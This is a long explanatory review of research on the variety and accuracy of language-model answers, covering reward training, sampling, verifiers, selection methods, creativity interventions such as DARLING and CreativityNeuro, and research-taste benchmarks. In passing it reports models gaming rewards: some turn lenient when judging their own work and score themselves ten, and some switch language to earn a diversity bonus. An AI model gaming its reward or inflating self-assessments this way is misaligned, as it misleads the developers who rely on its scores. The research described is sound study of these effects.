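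The researchers prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and answer length, common reward methods concentrate nearly all of a problem's probability on one strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate. If both results apply, training eventually leaves the model with fewer usable strategies than it needs, and accuracy drops sharply. Several training methods produced such drops in models from the Qwen and Phi families.

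The second theorem is harder to accept as a general rule, because a model could in principle have one reliable method for each problem and need no alternatives. The theorem also assumes that different questions have different answers. GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with only four options, does not meet that assumption, so accuracy on it did not have to collapse when strategies narrowed.

The researchers also prompted for particular strategies and found that distinct ones became increasingly inaccessible as training went on. This is a more serious loss than a low pass@k score, because a model that had merely stopped choosing a method should still be able to use it on request. But these training runs ended in failure, and developers who track accuracy would normally stop earlier or go back to a previous version. The result therefore shows what reward training can do if it continues too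 long, and finished assistants may have lost much less.

To prevent the collapse, the researchers gave the model descriptions of four different methods for each practice problem and added a penalty when it came to favor one method over the others. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 43.3 percent with ordinary training to 56.7 percent, and pass@128 improved by 32.6 points. The descriptions alone left accuracy at 43.3 percent, so they were evidently not enough without a penalty to keep one method from taking over.

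### Asking for several answers at once

Open-ended tasks usually have no correct answer to count, so researchers look for missing variety by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who traced some of the narrowing to raters' preference for familiar text, tested a method they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. In a variant, the user asks only for responses with a probability below 10 percent.

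They expected this to work because the most likely list of jokes can be diverse even when the most likely single joke is familiar. They compared the method with ordinary prompts for writing poems, stories and jokes, simulating conversations, answering questions with many valid answers, and generating training data. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and each method produced the same total number of responses.

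In creative writing, responses from verbalized sampling were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as those from direct prompting, and human ratings were 25.7 percent higher. The method recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's variety. Larger models tended to benefit more, and tests of factual accuracy and safety showed no loss. When the task was to name a US state, direct prompting kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote beside its answers, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

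Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling seems to come from asking for a list of answers rather than from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to a question, and found that verbalized sampling did about as well or worse. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2 percent when it also had to give probabilities. For a small Llama model, adding probabilities to the same prompt helped slightly. Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality fell when they requested too many responses at once, so they used small batches, such as five jokes at a time.

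These results count against the claim that finished models lack a divergent ability, because the models could write varied jokes and stories without retraining.

However, a varied list does not prove that the model retains the base model's original distribution. The variety may come from the model avoiding items already on the list. The probabilities it writes for its answers also need not match how often it would give them. Writing another joke is also easier than finding a rare solution to a hard problem. If a model reaches that solution once in 2,000 tries, asking for five solutions may well produce five versions of the same mistake.

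### Training a model out of a point of view

A prompt can recover alternatives only if the model still responds to it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether post-training weakens that response. They used questions about everyday decisions in which two reasonable actions reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards each value. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model. They also used preference tuning on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning from a reward model on the Llama model.

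As intended, the fine-tuned models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. But as training continued, the models became worse at answering from the opposite side when the prompt described that side and told them to follow it. All three training methods had this effect, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse in preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

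A model that fails to follow such an instruction may be unable to identify which answer fits the other side, or it may be able to and still give its usual answer. To tell these cases apart, Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models could identify which of the two actions matched a described value. This ability often declined at about the same rate as the ability to follow the instruction, so they classed most failures as "can't" and only a small share as "won't".

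Their own results suggest that "can't" is too strong. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched both values to the right actions, which guessing would achieve about a quarter of the time. The fully trained Llama model scored near zero, as one would expect if it picked the trained action whichever value the question named, out of habit more than ignorance. Some partly trained models that no longer chose the opposite action from a pair could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with more training.

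The ability also came back quickly when Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the Llama model on the matching questions alone. Its scores for matching values and for following instructions both rose from near zero to over 90 percent, while its default answers stayed mostly on the trained side. Teaching a model six pairs of cultural values from scratch would probably take much longer, so most of that knowledge must have survived. However, the matching questions and the instructions were worded similarly, which may have made the recovery look more complete than it was.

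The experiment shows that a failed prompt, like 256 failed draws, is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. Users who cannot retrain the model, though, have no way to get a perspective that no prompt can bring out. The experiment does not show how far any finished assistant has lost other perspectives, because it deliberately pushed models towards a single side, whereas companies train assistants on many goals at once.

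## How well models choose among their own candidates

A rare correct answer is useful only if the system can pick it out. Pass@k doesn't measure that step, but a user usually receives only one answer. The selection gap is the difference between pass@k and the accuracy of the answer the user receives. A system like AlphaEvolve avoids most of this gap by running every candidate through an outside check. Other systems rely on a vote, a reward model or a language model's own judgment. If training has made models "convergent" in the popular sense, which includes choosing well among ideas, they should be good at picking out correct answers.

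### Five correct answers in a hundred

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 5 percent of the time. The chance that 100 independent samples include at least one correct answer is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

so pass@100 is 99.4 percent. Suppose also that one particular wrong answer appears 20 percent of the time, and that the remaining wrong answers are all different. An average set of 100 then contains 5 correct answers and 20 copies of the common mistake, and majority voting returns the mistake. The correct answer wins the vote in only about one set in a thousand. With a single sample, the model would have been right one time in twenty, so the extra samples have made the result worse.

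A fallible checker does much better. Suppose it accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. From an average set, it accepts 4.5 correct answers and 9.5 wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted answers is correct about 32 percent of the time.

| How the system chooses from 100 samples | Chance of returning a correct answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Random pick | 5 |
| Majority vote | 0.1 |
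| Checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers, then a random pick | 32 |
| The same checker, then a vote | about 80 |
| Checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers, then a random pick | 82 |
| Exact check | 99.4 |

Adding a vote helps because the checker leaves only about two copies of the common mistake, against 4.5 correct answers. This assumes that the checker is no more likely to accept the common mistake than any other wrong answer. That may well be false when a model checks its own work, since whatever led it to make the mistake could also lead it to accept the mistake.

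*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of a vote approaches a fixed limit as the number of samples grows. For a plain vote, the limit depends only on how the model distributes its answers. For a vote weighted by a reward model's scores, it also depends on those scores, and the paper concludes informally that any reward model better than random raises it. But a reward model only slightly better than random would not change the result on the problem above. The mistake is four times as common as the correct answer, so the correct answer wins only if its average score is more than four times as high. A checker that accepts 70 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones is better than random, but the vote would still return the mistake.

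### Votes that stop improving

In an early experiment, *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how large the selection gap can become. They used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to draw up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. The model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9 percent of the problems with 100 samples, and to 98.4 percent with 10,000. The researchers then tried to pick out the correct answers by majority vote, by a reward model's highest score, and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5 to 41.4 percent of problems answered correctly. The extra 9,900 samples per problem therefore produced correct answers to about 20 more problems, but no selection method gained more than about one.

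More variety would hardly have helped these voting methods, because an answer that appears once in a thousand samples cannot win a vote. Variety can help when answers can be checked exactly. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests, Brown and colleagues raised a DeepSeek model's success rate from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250 attempts. The same tests selected and graded the successful attempts, so a programmer with weaker tests would gain less.

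Brown and colleagues read 105 written arguments that had led to correct answers on GSM8K and judged 96 of them sound. Most of these answers were therefore not lucky guesses, and a better judge could have used the arguments to recognize them as correct. Brown and colleagues also found faults in the automatic checks. About 11 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. In a set of competition programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions known to be correct, in some cases because they accepted only one output where several were right.

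*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found the same pattern with newer methods. It drew 32 answers from a Qwen model to each question in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. Perfect selection, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one among the samples, would have scored 87.9 percent, and majority voting scored 77.1. The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity, to predict which answers were correct. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score gave 77.8 percent. The probe was 2.4 points below perfect selection with two samples and 10.1 points below it with 32. Part of that increase is probably luck, since a model that guesses among a few plausible names will eventually produce the right one.

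Voting works well when the model is usually right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) looked only at problems where 32 samples included both correct and wrong answers. Voting chose correctly on about 75 percent of these in both GSM8K and Countdown, a number puzzle. It was nearly perfect when most samples were correct. On GSM8K problems where most samples were wrong, it chose correctly 19 percent of the time, slightly less than the 22 percent for a random pick. Choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability did worse than voting on GSM8K overall, at 63 percent. A second model trained to score answers cut the error rate on Countdown from 24.7 to 3.1 percent, but on GSM8K it was only about a percentage point more accurate than voting.

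### Votes that penalise variety

Majority voting assumes that correct answers agree with one another. That suits Guilford's convergent production, where there is one accepted answer, but it works against a model that produces several good ones. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, give an example in which 60 percent of a model's answers are valid, spread evenly over four different answers, and the other 40 percent are all the same mistake. Each valid answer has only 15 percent of the votes, so the mistake wins, although a random pick would be right 60 percent of the time. In general, if a share ρ of the answers is valid and divides evenly among M alternatives, a single shared mistake wins a large enough vote whenever

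M > ρ / (1 − ρ)

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.5, so even two valid alternatives would lose the vote. A narrower model with the same 60 percent accuracy would win if its correct answers were all the same. Measuring the value of variety by majority voting can therefore underestimate it on tasks with several right answers.

Vaidya and colleagues tested this with questions about cause and effect, such as which variables a researcher should control for when estimating the effect of a treatment. Several sets are often valid, and a program can check any proposed set against a diagram of the causes. Every method in the table chose from the same eight candidates for each question. The figures in the middle four rows were calculated from the differences that Vaidya and colleagues report.

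| Selection method | Correct answers returned (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact check of the causal rules | 42.1 |
| Majority vote | 30.8 |
| Reward model | 30.5 |
| The model's own stated confidence | 30.0 |
| Another language model as judge | 27.3 |
| Check of the format only | 23.5 |

A judge model with 72 billion parameters only matched voting. In a separate test with 32 candidates, the exact check reached 57.9 percent and voting reached 32.5 percent, which was no better than voting did with 16 candidates.

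The exact check applied the same rule as the final grading, so these results show the benefit of having such a check rather than the performance of a new kind of judge. In a harder test, the models received a written description instead of a diagram and drew their own diagram to go with each answer. The program could check the answer only against that diagram, which might be wrong, but this check still beat voting by 14 to 24 points. The method works only for problems that a program can express in formal rules, which excludes most writing and most decisions about what to research.

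### When a model gains from checking itself

People often assume that checking an answer is easier than finding one. If so, a model could improve by judging its own work. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity that tests this assumption. Let f be the model that generates answers and J(f) their average score, which is simply accuracy when a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A verifier g gives each answer y a score s(y), and a function w turns that score into a weight. Reweighting the answers gives a new distribution,

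f′(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w( s(y) )

and the generation-verification gap is the improvement in the average score:

gap(f, g) = J(f′) − J(f)

If w keeps only the answers that score above a threshold, the generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all of them. For the earlier example of a checker that accepts 10 percent of wrong answers, the gap is 32 − 5 = 27 percentage points. If w(s) is exp(s/β), the new distribution is the optimum of the KL-penalised training objective with the verifier's score as the reward. The generation-verification gap is large when checking helps a great deal, unlike the selection gap, which is large when the current method of choosing leaves many correct answers unused.

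Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families by having each model generate 128 answers to each question and then judge its own answers. They found no useful gap in several situations.

- The smallest models gained nothing from almost any form of checking in mathematics, although they could solve some of the problems.
- On factual questions, the gap was below one point at every size. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 41 percent correctly and gained at most 0.3 points. Recognising the right name takes the same knowledge as producing it.
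- On small Sudoku puzzles, models with up to seven billion parameters gained nothing, while the 72-billion-parameter model rose from 8.8 to 25.8 percent.

The Sudoku result is the most surprising because the check is so simple. A completed four-by-four grid is correct if every row, column and box contains each number once and the printed numbers are unchanged. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' training text included people checking mathematics but not Sudoku. A model may therefore be unable to do even an easy check. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may have no trouble with such puzzles.

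The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers that the models themselves had accepted. Pass@k rose at small k and fell at large k, as it often does after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Song and colleagues suggest that the models discarded rare correct answers because they could not recognise them. Poor judgment can therefore narrow the range of answers a model produces, even without external rewards.

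A stronger verifier increased the gap, while a stronger generator reduced it because its mistakes were harder to spot. Both effects occur when a model that judges itself improves. With a suitable way of checking, the gap grew with the compute used to train the base model when measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement.

Some apparent gains from checking come from the verifier solving the problem afresh and picking whichever candidate matches its own answer. This is convergent production rather than judgment, even if engineers call it evaluation. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates solving from judging by measuring how much a verifier gains from seeing the candidates. Five verifiers chose among the same candidate answers to questions about videos. The weakest gained the most from seeing them, though weak verifiers also tended to favour answers by their position in the list.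 Whether a verifier beat the majority vote depended mainly on how much room for improvement the vote left, and less on the verifier's strength. In the best case, using a different model as the verifier added 7.9 points to the vote's score on one test.

### Whether reward training improves judging

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for solving problems, not for judging solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to solve problems also makes it better at judging solutions. For each of three Qwen2.5 models, they trained one copy to solve mathematics problems and another only to say whether a given solution was correct. The table shows how accurately each version judged solutions written by a separate model.

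| Parameters | Before training (%) | Trained to solve (%) | Trained to check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not improve checking. The results for the two smaller models fit this conclusion, and one of them became worse at checking. But the largest model improved at checking by 4.4 points after learning to solve, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from learning to check. Three models from one family are too few to tell whether larger models generally benefit this way.

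Training in the other direction, from checking to solving, worked more reliably. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the models trained only to check answers scored 21.7, 29.5 and 38.4 percent when they had to solve the problems themselves, while the models trained to solve scored 20.2, 28.5 and 38.9 percent. The largest checking model also wrote about a quarter as much text per problem. These results could mean that learning to judge answers helps a model produce them, as Chen and colleagues suggest. But checking a mathematical answer often involves working it out again, so the training may have included much practice at solving.

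Reward training can evidently improve judging if it rewards correct judgments, but this requires someone who already knows which solutions are correct. If the reward comes from the model's own judgments, the model can increase it by becoming lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained models this way and found that their judgments became too permissive unless the training included an explicit correction. Song and colleagues had already seen signs of leniency in base models without any such training. When they asked the models to score their own answers out of ten, every model gave ten most often.

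### Ranking research ideas

Many choices, such as which story is best or which experiment is worth running, have no answer key, so researchers can only compare a model's judgment with that of experts, who disagree among themselves. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on open-ended writing, reward models were less reliable when the candidates were about equally good.

TASTE, a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, applies this approach to research on AI safety. A Claude model wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers compared them in pairs and picked the better one. For the final test, Anthropic selected 92 pairs on which the researchers agreed. It estimates that another human researcher would agree with their judgments 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With so few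 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model was probably better than chance and almost certainly worse than a human researcher.

Models do better at designing a study than at choosing its question. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. In blind comparisons, doctoral students and language models judged each proposal against a condensed version of a paper by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 percent of the time, while almost all the leading models from 2026 won more often than they lost. But the graders still mostly found Snyder's questions more valuable.

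The second result is hard to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question in their field may not be stable enough for a model to learn. The rules for judging a design are firmer. For example, a design should separate the effect of a policy from other differences between the places that adopted it. The comparison also somewhat favours the models on design, because methods have improved since some of Snyder's papers appeared decades ago.

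In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and, rather than asking for opinions, compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did far worse on specific approaches. This measure treats the research community's choices as the standard, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss. It also combines producing ideas with evaluating them, because a model can fail by never thinking of an approach or by thinking of it and choosing another.

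METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

### Choosing the next experiment

The best result for models comes from a task between these open-ended judgments and problems with an exact check. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured how well models choose experiments for a given research problem. In each of its eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to decide what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill do not affect the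 comparison.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for eight tasks, an average of three per task, and used the best attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, needing about 43 percent as much experimental computing to reach the same score. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably ahead, but its lead could be small. The standard would have been more demanding if all 24 experts had attempted every task.

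The best models' efficiency, or how quickly they reached a given result, had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, however, kept doubling about every 14.6 months.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite their own test of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. TasteVal's results are consistent with this, because people chose its research problems and every experiment returned a result that the model could use to correct its course. A model deciding whether a problem is worth months of work gets no such feedback until much later.

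The evidence for a gap is better than the evidence that it is growing. A single round of rejected papers cannot show a trend, though Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. Hall and Myers found that over several years models improved rapidly at study design, which has no automatic check either. Models made much less progress on choosing questions, where even the human graders could not agree. Open-ended tasks may therefore differ from one another as much as they differ from verifiable ones, and models may improve fastest where experts share a standard that training can teach.

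## Whether wide generation and accuracy can be separated inside one model

If reward training makes models convergent thinkers, developers should be able to make a model's answers more varied without making it less accurate (the third prediction), and it should help to generate ideas in one stage and choose among them in another (the fourth). Researchers have tried to make answers more varied by changing a model's weights (parameters), its reward or its prompt.

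### Amplifying the weights behind creative answers

*CreativityNeuro* changes the weights of a trained model in three steps, without further training. The researchers wrote six sets of prompts, each with ten that call for something creative and ten that do not. One set contrasts short instructions such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and another contrasts unusual story openings with standard ones.

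1. Run the model on both kinds of prompt and give every weight an importance score for each kind. A weight w multiplies an incoming signal x, and its score is the sum of |w| × |x| over all the tokens in the prompts.
2. In each layer of the network, list the weights with the highest scores on the creative prompts (between 1 and 20 percent of them), then remove any that also score highly on the other prompts.
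3. Multiply the weights still on the list by 1 + α. At an α of 0.5, each of them grows by half.

Suppose a weight of 0.2 receives signals that add up to 300 on the creative prompts and 100 on the others. Multiplying the weight by these totals gives scores of 60 and 20. If the cut-off is 50 on both lists, the method amplifies the weight. The weight is the same in both calculations, so the lists differ only because the signals inside the model differ.

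The researchers tested six assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the Divergent Association Task, the altered models scored on average at the 94th percentile of people, and the largest gain was 14 percentile points. Showing the unaltered models examples of creative prompts raised them only to the 88th percentile. Prompt sets unrelated to the task also produced significant gains, so the method was not just amplifying knowledge of the test.

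These scores probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers tried at least 96 combinations of settings for each model on this task and reported the best. The lists may also just have become more random, as Nakajima and colleagues' results with random nouns imply.

The change in repetition is easier to interpret. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5 percent of the words in its lists before the alteration and 15.3 percent afterwards. The effect was much smaller on longer answers, where the similarity between one model's answers fell by 2.4 percent when it listed uses for everyday objects and by 5.5 percent when it invented game-show challenges.

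The researchers then had 720 people rate these uses and challenges. Each person rated five answers from an original model and five from its altered version, without knowing which was which. The researchers had already fixed the settings, so these results do not come from picking the best of many settings. The altered models' uses scored 0.36 standard deviations higher for originality and 0.43 higher for surprise. Their challenges scored 0.40 higher for originality and 0.24 higher for creativity. A difference of 0.36 means that a random answer from the altered model would score higher than one from the original about 60 percent of the time.

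Usefulness ratings fell for the altered models. One proposed hollowing out a book and gluing in strips of wood to make a giant marimba, which people rated as very original but not very useful. The researchers expected this, because the more original uses from the unaltered models also tended to be less useful, with a correlation of −0.49. Their overall measure of how well the models combined originality, surprise and usefulness was 15 percent higher for the altered models, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The method may therefore have moved the models along an existing trade-off between originality and usefulness, as would happen if a single setting controlled both.

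Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes, matched the weight changes on the word task but did not reliably improve people's ratings of the longer answers. A method can therefore raise a divergent-thinking score without producing a more general change.

### Shielding the weights that matter for knowledge

The researchers next tested whether creative weights are separate from the weights that matter for factual questions. In each of five runs, they gave each model 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects. Amplifying the creative weights cut accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, or about 16 questions in 500.

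The researchers then added 20 MMLU questions to the uncreative prompts, so that the method would leave unchanged any weight that scored highly on them. If divergent thinking and factual reasoning used different weights, this should have restored the lost accuracy while keeping the gain in divergent thinking. The added questions removed about half of the weights from the list, and scores on the Divergent Association Task rose by another 1.3 percentile points, but MMLU accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. The researchers conclude that the two abilities are "non-separable in weight space".

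*CreativityNeuro* also suggests that the scoring method itself may have caused the result. Engineers developed this kind of score to choose which weights to delete, and a weight that is safe to delete may not be safe to enlarge. The shielding experiment makes this explanation more plausible. If the scores had identified the weights that MMLU depends on, sparing those weights should have reduced the damage, but it did not. Twenty questions are also few for a test that covers 57 subjects. On the other hand, the scoring comes from an earlier method that improved results on a mathematics test without lowering MMLU scores, so the technique can separate some abilities.

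Amplifying so many weights at once might also harm a model regardless of what those weights do. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen weights would show how much of the 3.1 points comes from this general damage.

MMLU is only a proxy for convergent production. Its questions supply four possible answers, and many are hard mainly because they require knowing a fact, which Guilford would have classed as memory or cognition. A test such as GSM8K, in which the model has to work out and write a single correct answer, would be closer to his definition.

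Even if the loss is real, it is small compared with the 28 points that Agostino's Joyce-trained model lost on easy science questions. It is also unclear what that model gained. Agostino measured variety in words rather than in ideas, and his main evidence for a rich vocabulary was a high Yule's K, a statistic that normally rises when a text repeats its words.

### Rewarding answers that are both good and different

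Developers can also change the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced a method called DARLING, which scores each answer partly by comparing it with others to the same prompt. The model writes a batch of answers, and a reward model or an automatic check scores the quality of each. A separate classifier then groups the answers that mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that are outside its group, and

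reward = quality × diversity

In the Alternate Additions puzzle, suppose a model writes 3+4 six times, 1+2+4 once and a wrong sum once. Each answer's score is the fraction of the other answers it differs from, multiplied by its quality. Each 3+4 differs from two of the other seven answers, so it scores 2/7, or about 0.29. The 1+2+4 differs from all seven and scores 1. The wrong sum also differs from all seven, but its quality is 0, so it scores 0. Adding the two values instead of multiplying them would reward the wrong sum for being unusual.

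Li and colleagues trained two Llama assistants on 10,000 real chatbot requests. They compared DARLING with ordinary GRPO and with a version of GRPO that gives higher rewards to unlikely answers. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. The other columns show the average number of different answers to the same prompt.

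| Version | Win rate, 8 billion parameters (%) | Different answers, 8 billion | Win rate, 70 billion (%) | Different answers, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.9 | 5.3 | 44.6 | 3.0 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.1 | 73.3 | 2.3 |
| GRPO, favouring improbable answers | 45.6 | 3.5 | 69.5 | 3.2 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.5 | 80.4 | 4.3 |

GRPO improved the smaller model's answers but made them much less varied, whereas DARLING improved them more and kept their variety. Part of DARLING's extra gain in quality came from leaving out a step that rescales the rewards in each batch to the same spread. When Li and colleagues removed that step from GRPO too, its win rate on the smaller model rose to 52.6 percent, more than halfway to DARLING's. The model still produced only 2.3 different answers per prompt, so the diversity reward does explain DARLING's variety.

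DARLING may make a model worse at other kinds of request. On a set of hard prompts outside creative writing, the smaller model won 31.1 percent of comparisons after DARLING training and 33.9 percent after GRPO training, although the margins of error overlap. One published example also shows a fault that may not be visible in a win rate. A user asks for the name of one shop that sells leather wallets and says that no explanation is needed. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it names three different shops in four tries, but gives a long justification each time.

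The mathematics results are stronger because an automatic check decides which answers are correct. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models and tested them on problems from four competitions. The table shows average results for the smaller, four-billion-parameter model. The "wording" row gives results for a version that measured diversity by counting unusual runs of words instead of grouping answers by meaning.

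| Version | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@128 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.3 | 50.2 |
| GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| Quality × wording | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| DARLING | 26.9 | 61.0 |

For the 14-billion-parameter model, DARLING beat GRPO by 1.9 points with one try and by 10.2 points with 128 tries. Li and colleagues suggest that rewarding variety makes the model explore more during training, so it finds correct solutions it would otherwise have missed. The largest gains came on the hardest of the four competitions, as expected if they are right.

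Rewarding unusual wording worked less well. The model often earned the extra reward by switching to another language or by commenting on how difficult the problem was. As with Sinha and colleagues' frequency correction, the result depends on the rule for deciding whether two answers are the same.

The results also bear on the fourth prediction, because pass@128 gives every model the same number of attempts and scores them all with one exact judge. DARLING's more varied model scores highest, as predicted, although its higher accuracy per try must account for part of the lead. But the base model scores below both trained models even with 128 tries, so sampling from it without further training and checking the results would solve fewer problems here.

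### Brainstorming before choosing

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. *Divergent-Convergent Thinking in Large Language Models for Creative Problem Generation* (Nguyen and Singla, 2025) proposed a prompt, based partly on Guilford's distinction, that has the model write a programming exercise in two stages within one answer. The model first lists unusual objects and situations connected with a given theme, such as cooking, ignoring the programming concept that the exercise has to teach. It then picks one idea and turns it into an exercise on that concept, going back to the list if the idea does not work.

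In the second stage, the model selects an idea, produces a working exercise from it, and judges whether the result meets the requirements. This stage is called convergent thinking, but it combines a choice with two of Guilford's operations, convergent production and evaluation.

A revised version of the paper, *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, compares this prompt with a plain request and with one that adds "Think step by step". For each of 20 combinations of theme and concept, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 50 exercises with each prompt. A Gemini model then rejected exercises that were faulty, unclear or off-topic. By the Vendi Score, the two-stage prompt produced the equivalent of about 12 different usable exercises, compared with about 8 for each of the other prompts.

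Three experts in teaching programming each grouped the exercises on one theme by hand. Among the usable exercises, they found about 16 groups from the two-stage prompt and 9 from the step-by-step prompt. They judged the two-stage exercise more novel in 97 percent of paired comparisons. They also rated the two-stage exercises slightly higher for validity and clarity, but each expert solved only three exercises from each prompt.

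The two-stage prompt increased variety without lowering quality in this experiment. Extra reasoning does not explain the gain, because the step-by-step prompt did no better than the plain one. But only the two-stage prompt included an instruction to look for "unusual, surprising, unconventional, and diverse ideas", and that instruction could have produced much of the gain without any separation into stages.

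Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give some reason to suspect this in *IDEAFix*, where they found that simple instructions to think outside the box increased novelty more than elaborate creativity methods that lead the model through a procedure. They did not test the two-stage prompt, and novelty is not the same as variety across many answers. A direct test would need two more prompts, one that adds the sentence about unusual ideas to the plain request and one that keeps the two stages but omits the sentence.

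### Two abilities or a better objective

DARLING is the best evidence that a model's answers can become more varied without becoming less accurate. Training with DARLING produced better and more varied answers than training the same models with GRPO. Li and colleagues also sampled from the trained Llama models at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and DARLING gave a better combination of quality and variety than GRPO across the range. If DARLING had only made the models more random, GRPO at a higher temperature should have matched it.

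The third prediction therefore holds in a weak form, since variety can increase without a matching loss of accuracy. This doesn't show that wide generation and accuracy are separate abilities. DARLING changes what training rewards, as do GX-Chen and colleagues' rescaled rewards, and a single mechanism could learn to give varied correct answers if only those earned high rewards. In DARLING's mathematics results, variety and accuracy also rose together, so the experiment did not change one while holding the other constant.

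To support the claim that wide generation and accuracy are separate abilities, researchers would need one intervention that changes variety without affecting accuracy, and another that changes accuracy without affecting variety. *CreativityNeuro* comes closest because it acts inside the model, but it lowered MMLU scores and usefulness. It also chose its weights by comparing responses to different instructions, so it may have built a permanent instruction to be unusual into the model. If so, that instruction was stronger than an ordinary one, because the prompt for the word task already told every model to be as original as possible.

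Two abilities can share weights without conflicting. *CreativityNeuro* suggests that if the abilities are entangled, a model may struggle to use both at full strength at once, and it cites the two-stage prompt as a way around this. With that prompt, a model brainstorms first and then writes a valid exercise, without any change to its weights. Developers may therefore be able to have a model use the two abilities one after the other, even if they cannot separate them inside the network.

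### Resemblance to brain activity

Brain scans could in principle show whether training for creativity and training for reasoning push a model in different directions. For each pair of objects, Ismayilzada and colleagues measured how much a person's brain activity differed between thinking of uses for one and thinking of uses for the other. They made the same comparison inside each model and correlated the two sets of differences. A score of 1 means the model matches a person's pattern as well as the average of the other people does.

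The comparison focused on the default mode network, a set of brain regions associated with creative thought. Before the models began to answer, larger models resembled activity in this network more closely, with a correlation of 0.55 between size and resemblance. Differences between kinds of training appeared only after the models began to answer.

To compare training methods, the researchers split the brain data by how creative raters had judged each person's answer, from 1 to 5. The reasoning-trained Llama model correlated negatively with the brain activity behind more creative answers, but this result depends heavily on the rating cutoff and the model family. The table gives the scores for two reasoning-trained models, using either the last token of each model's text or the average over all its tokens.

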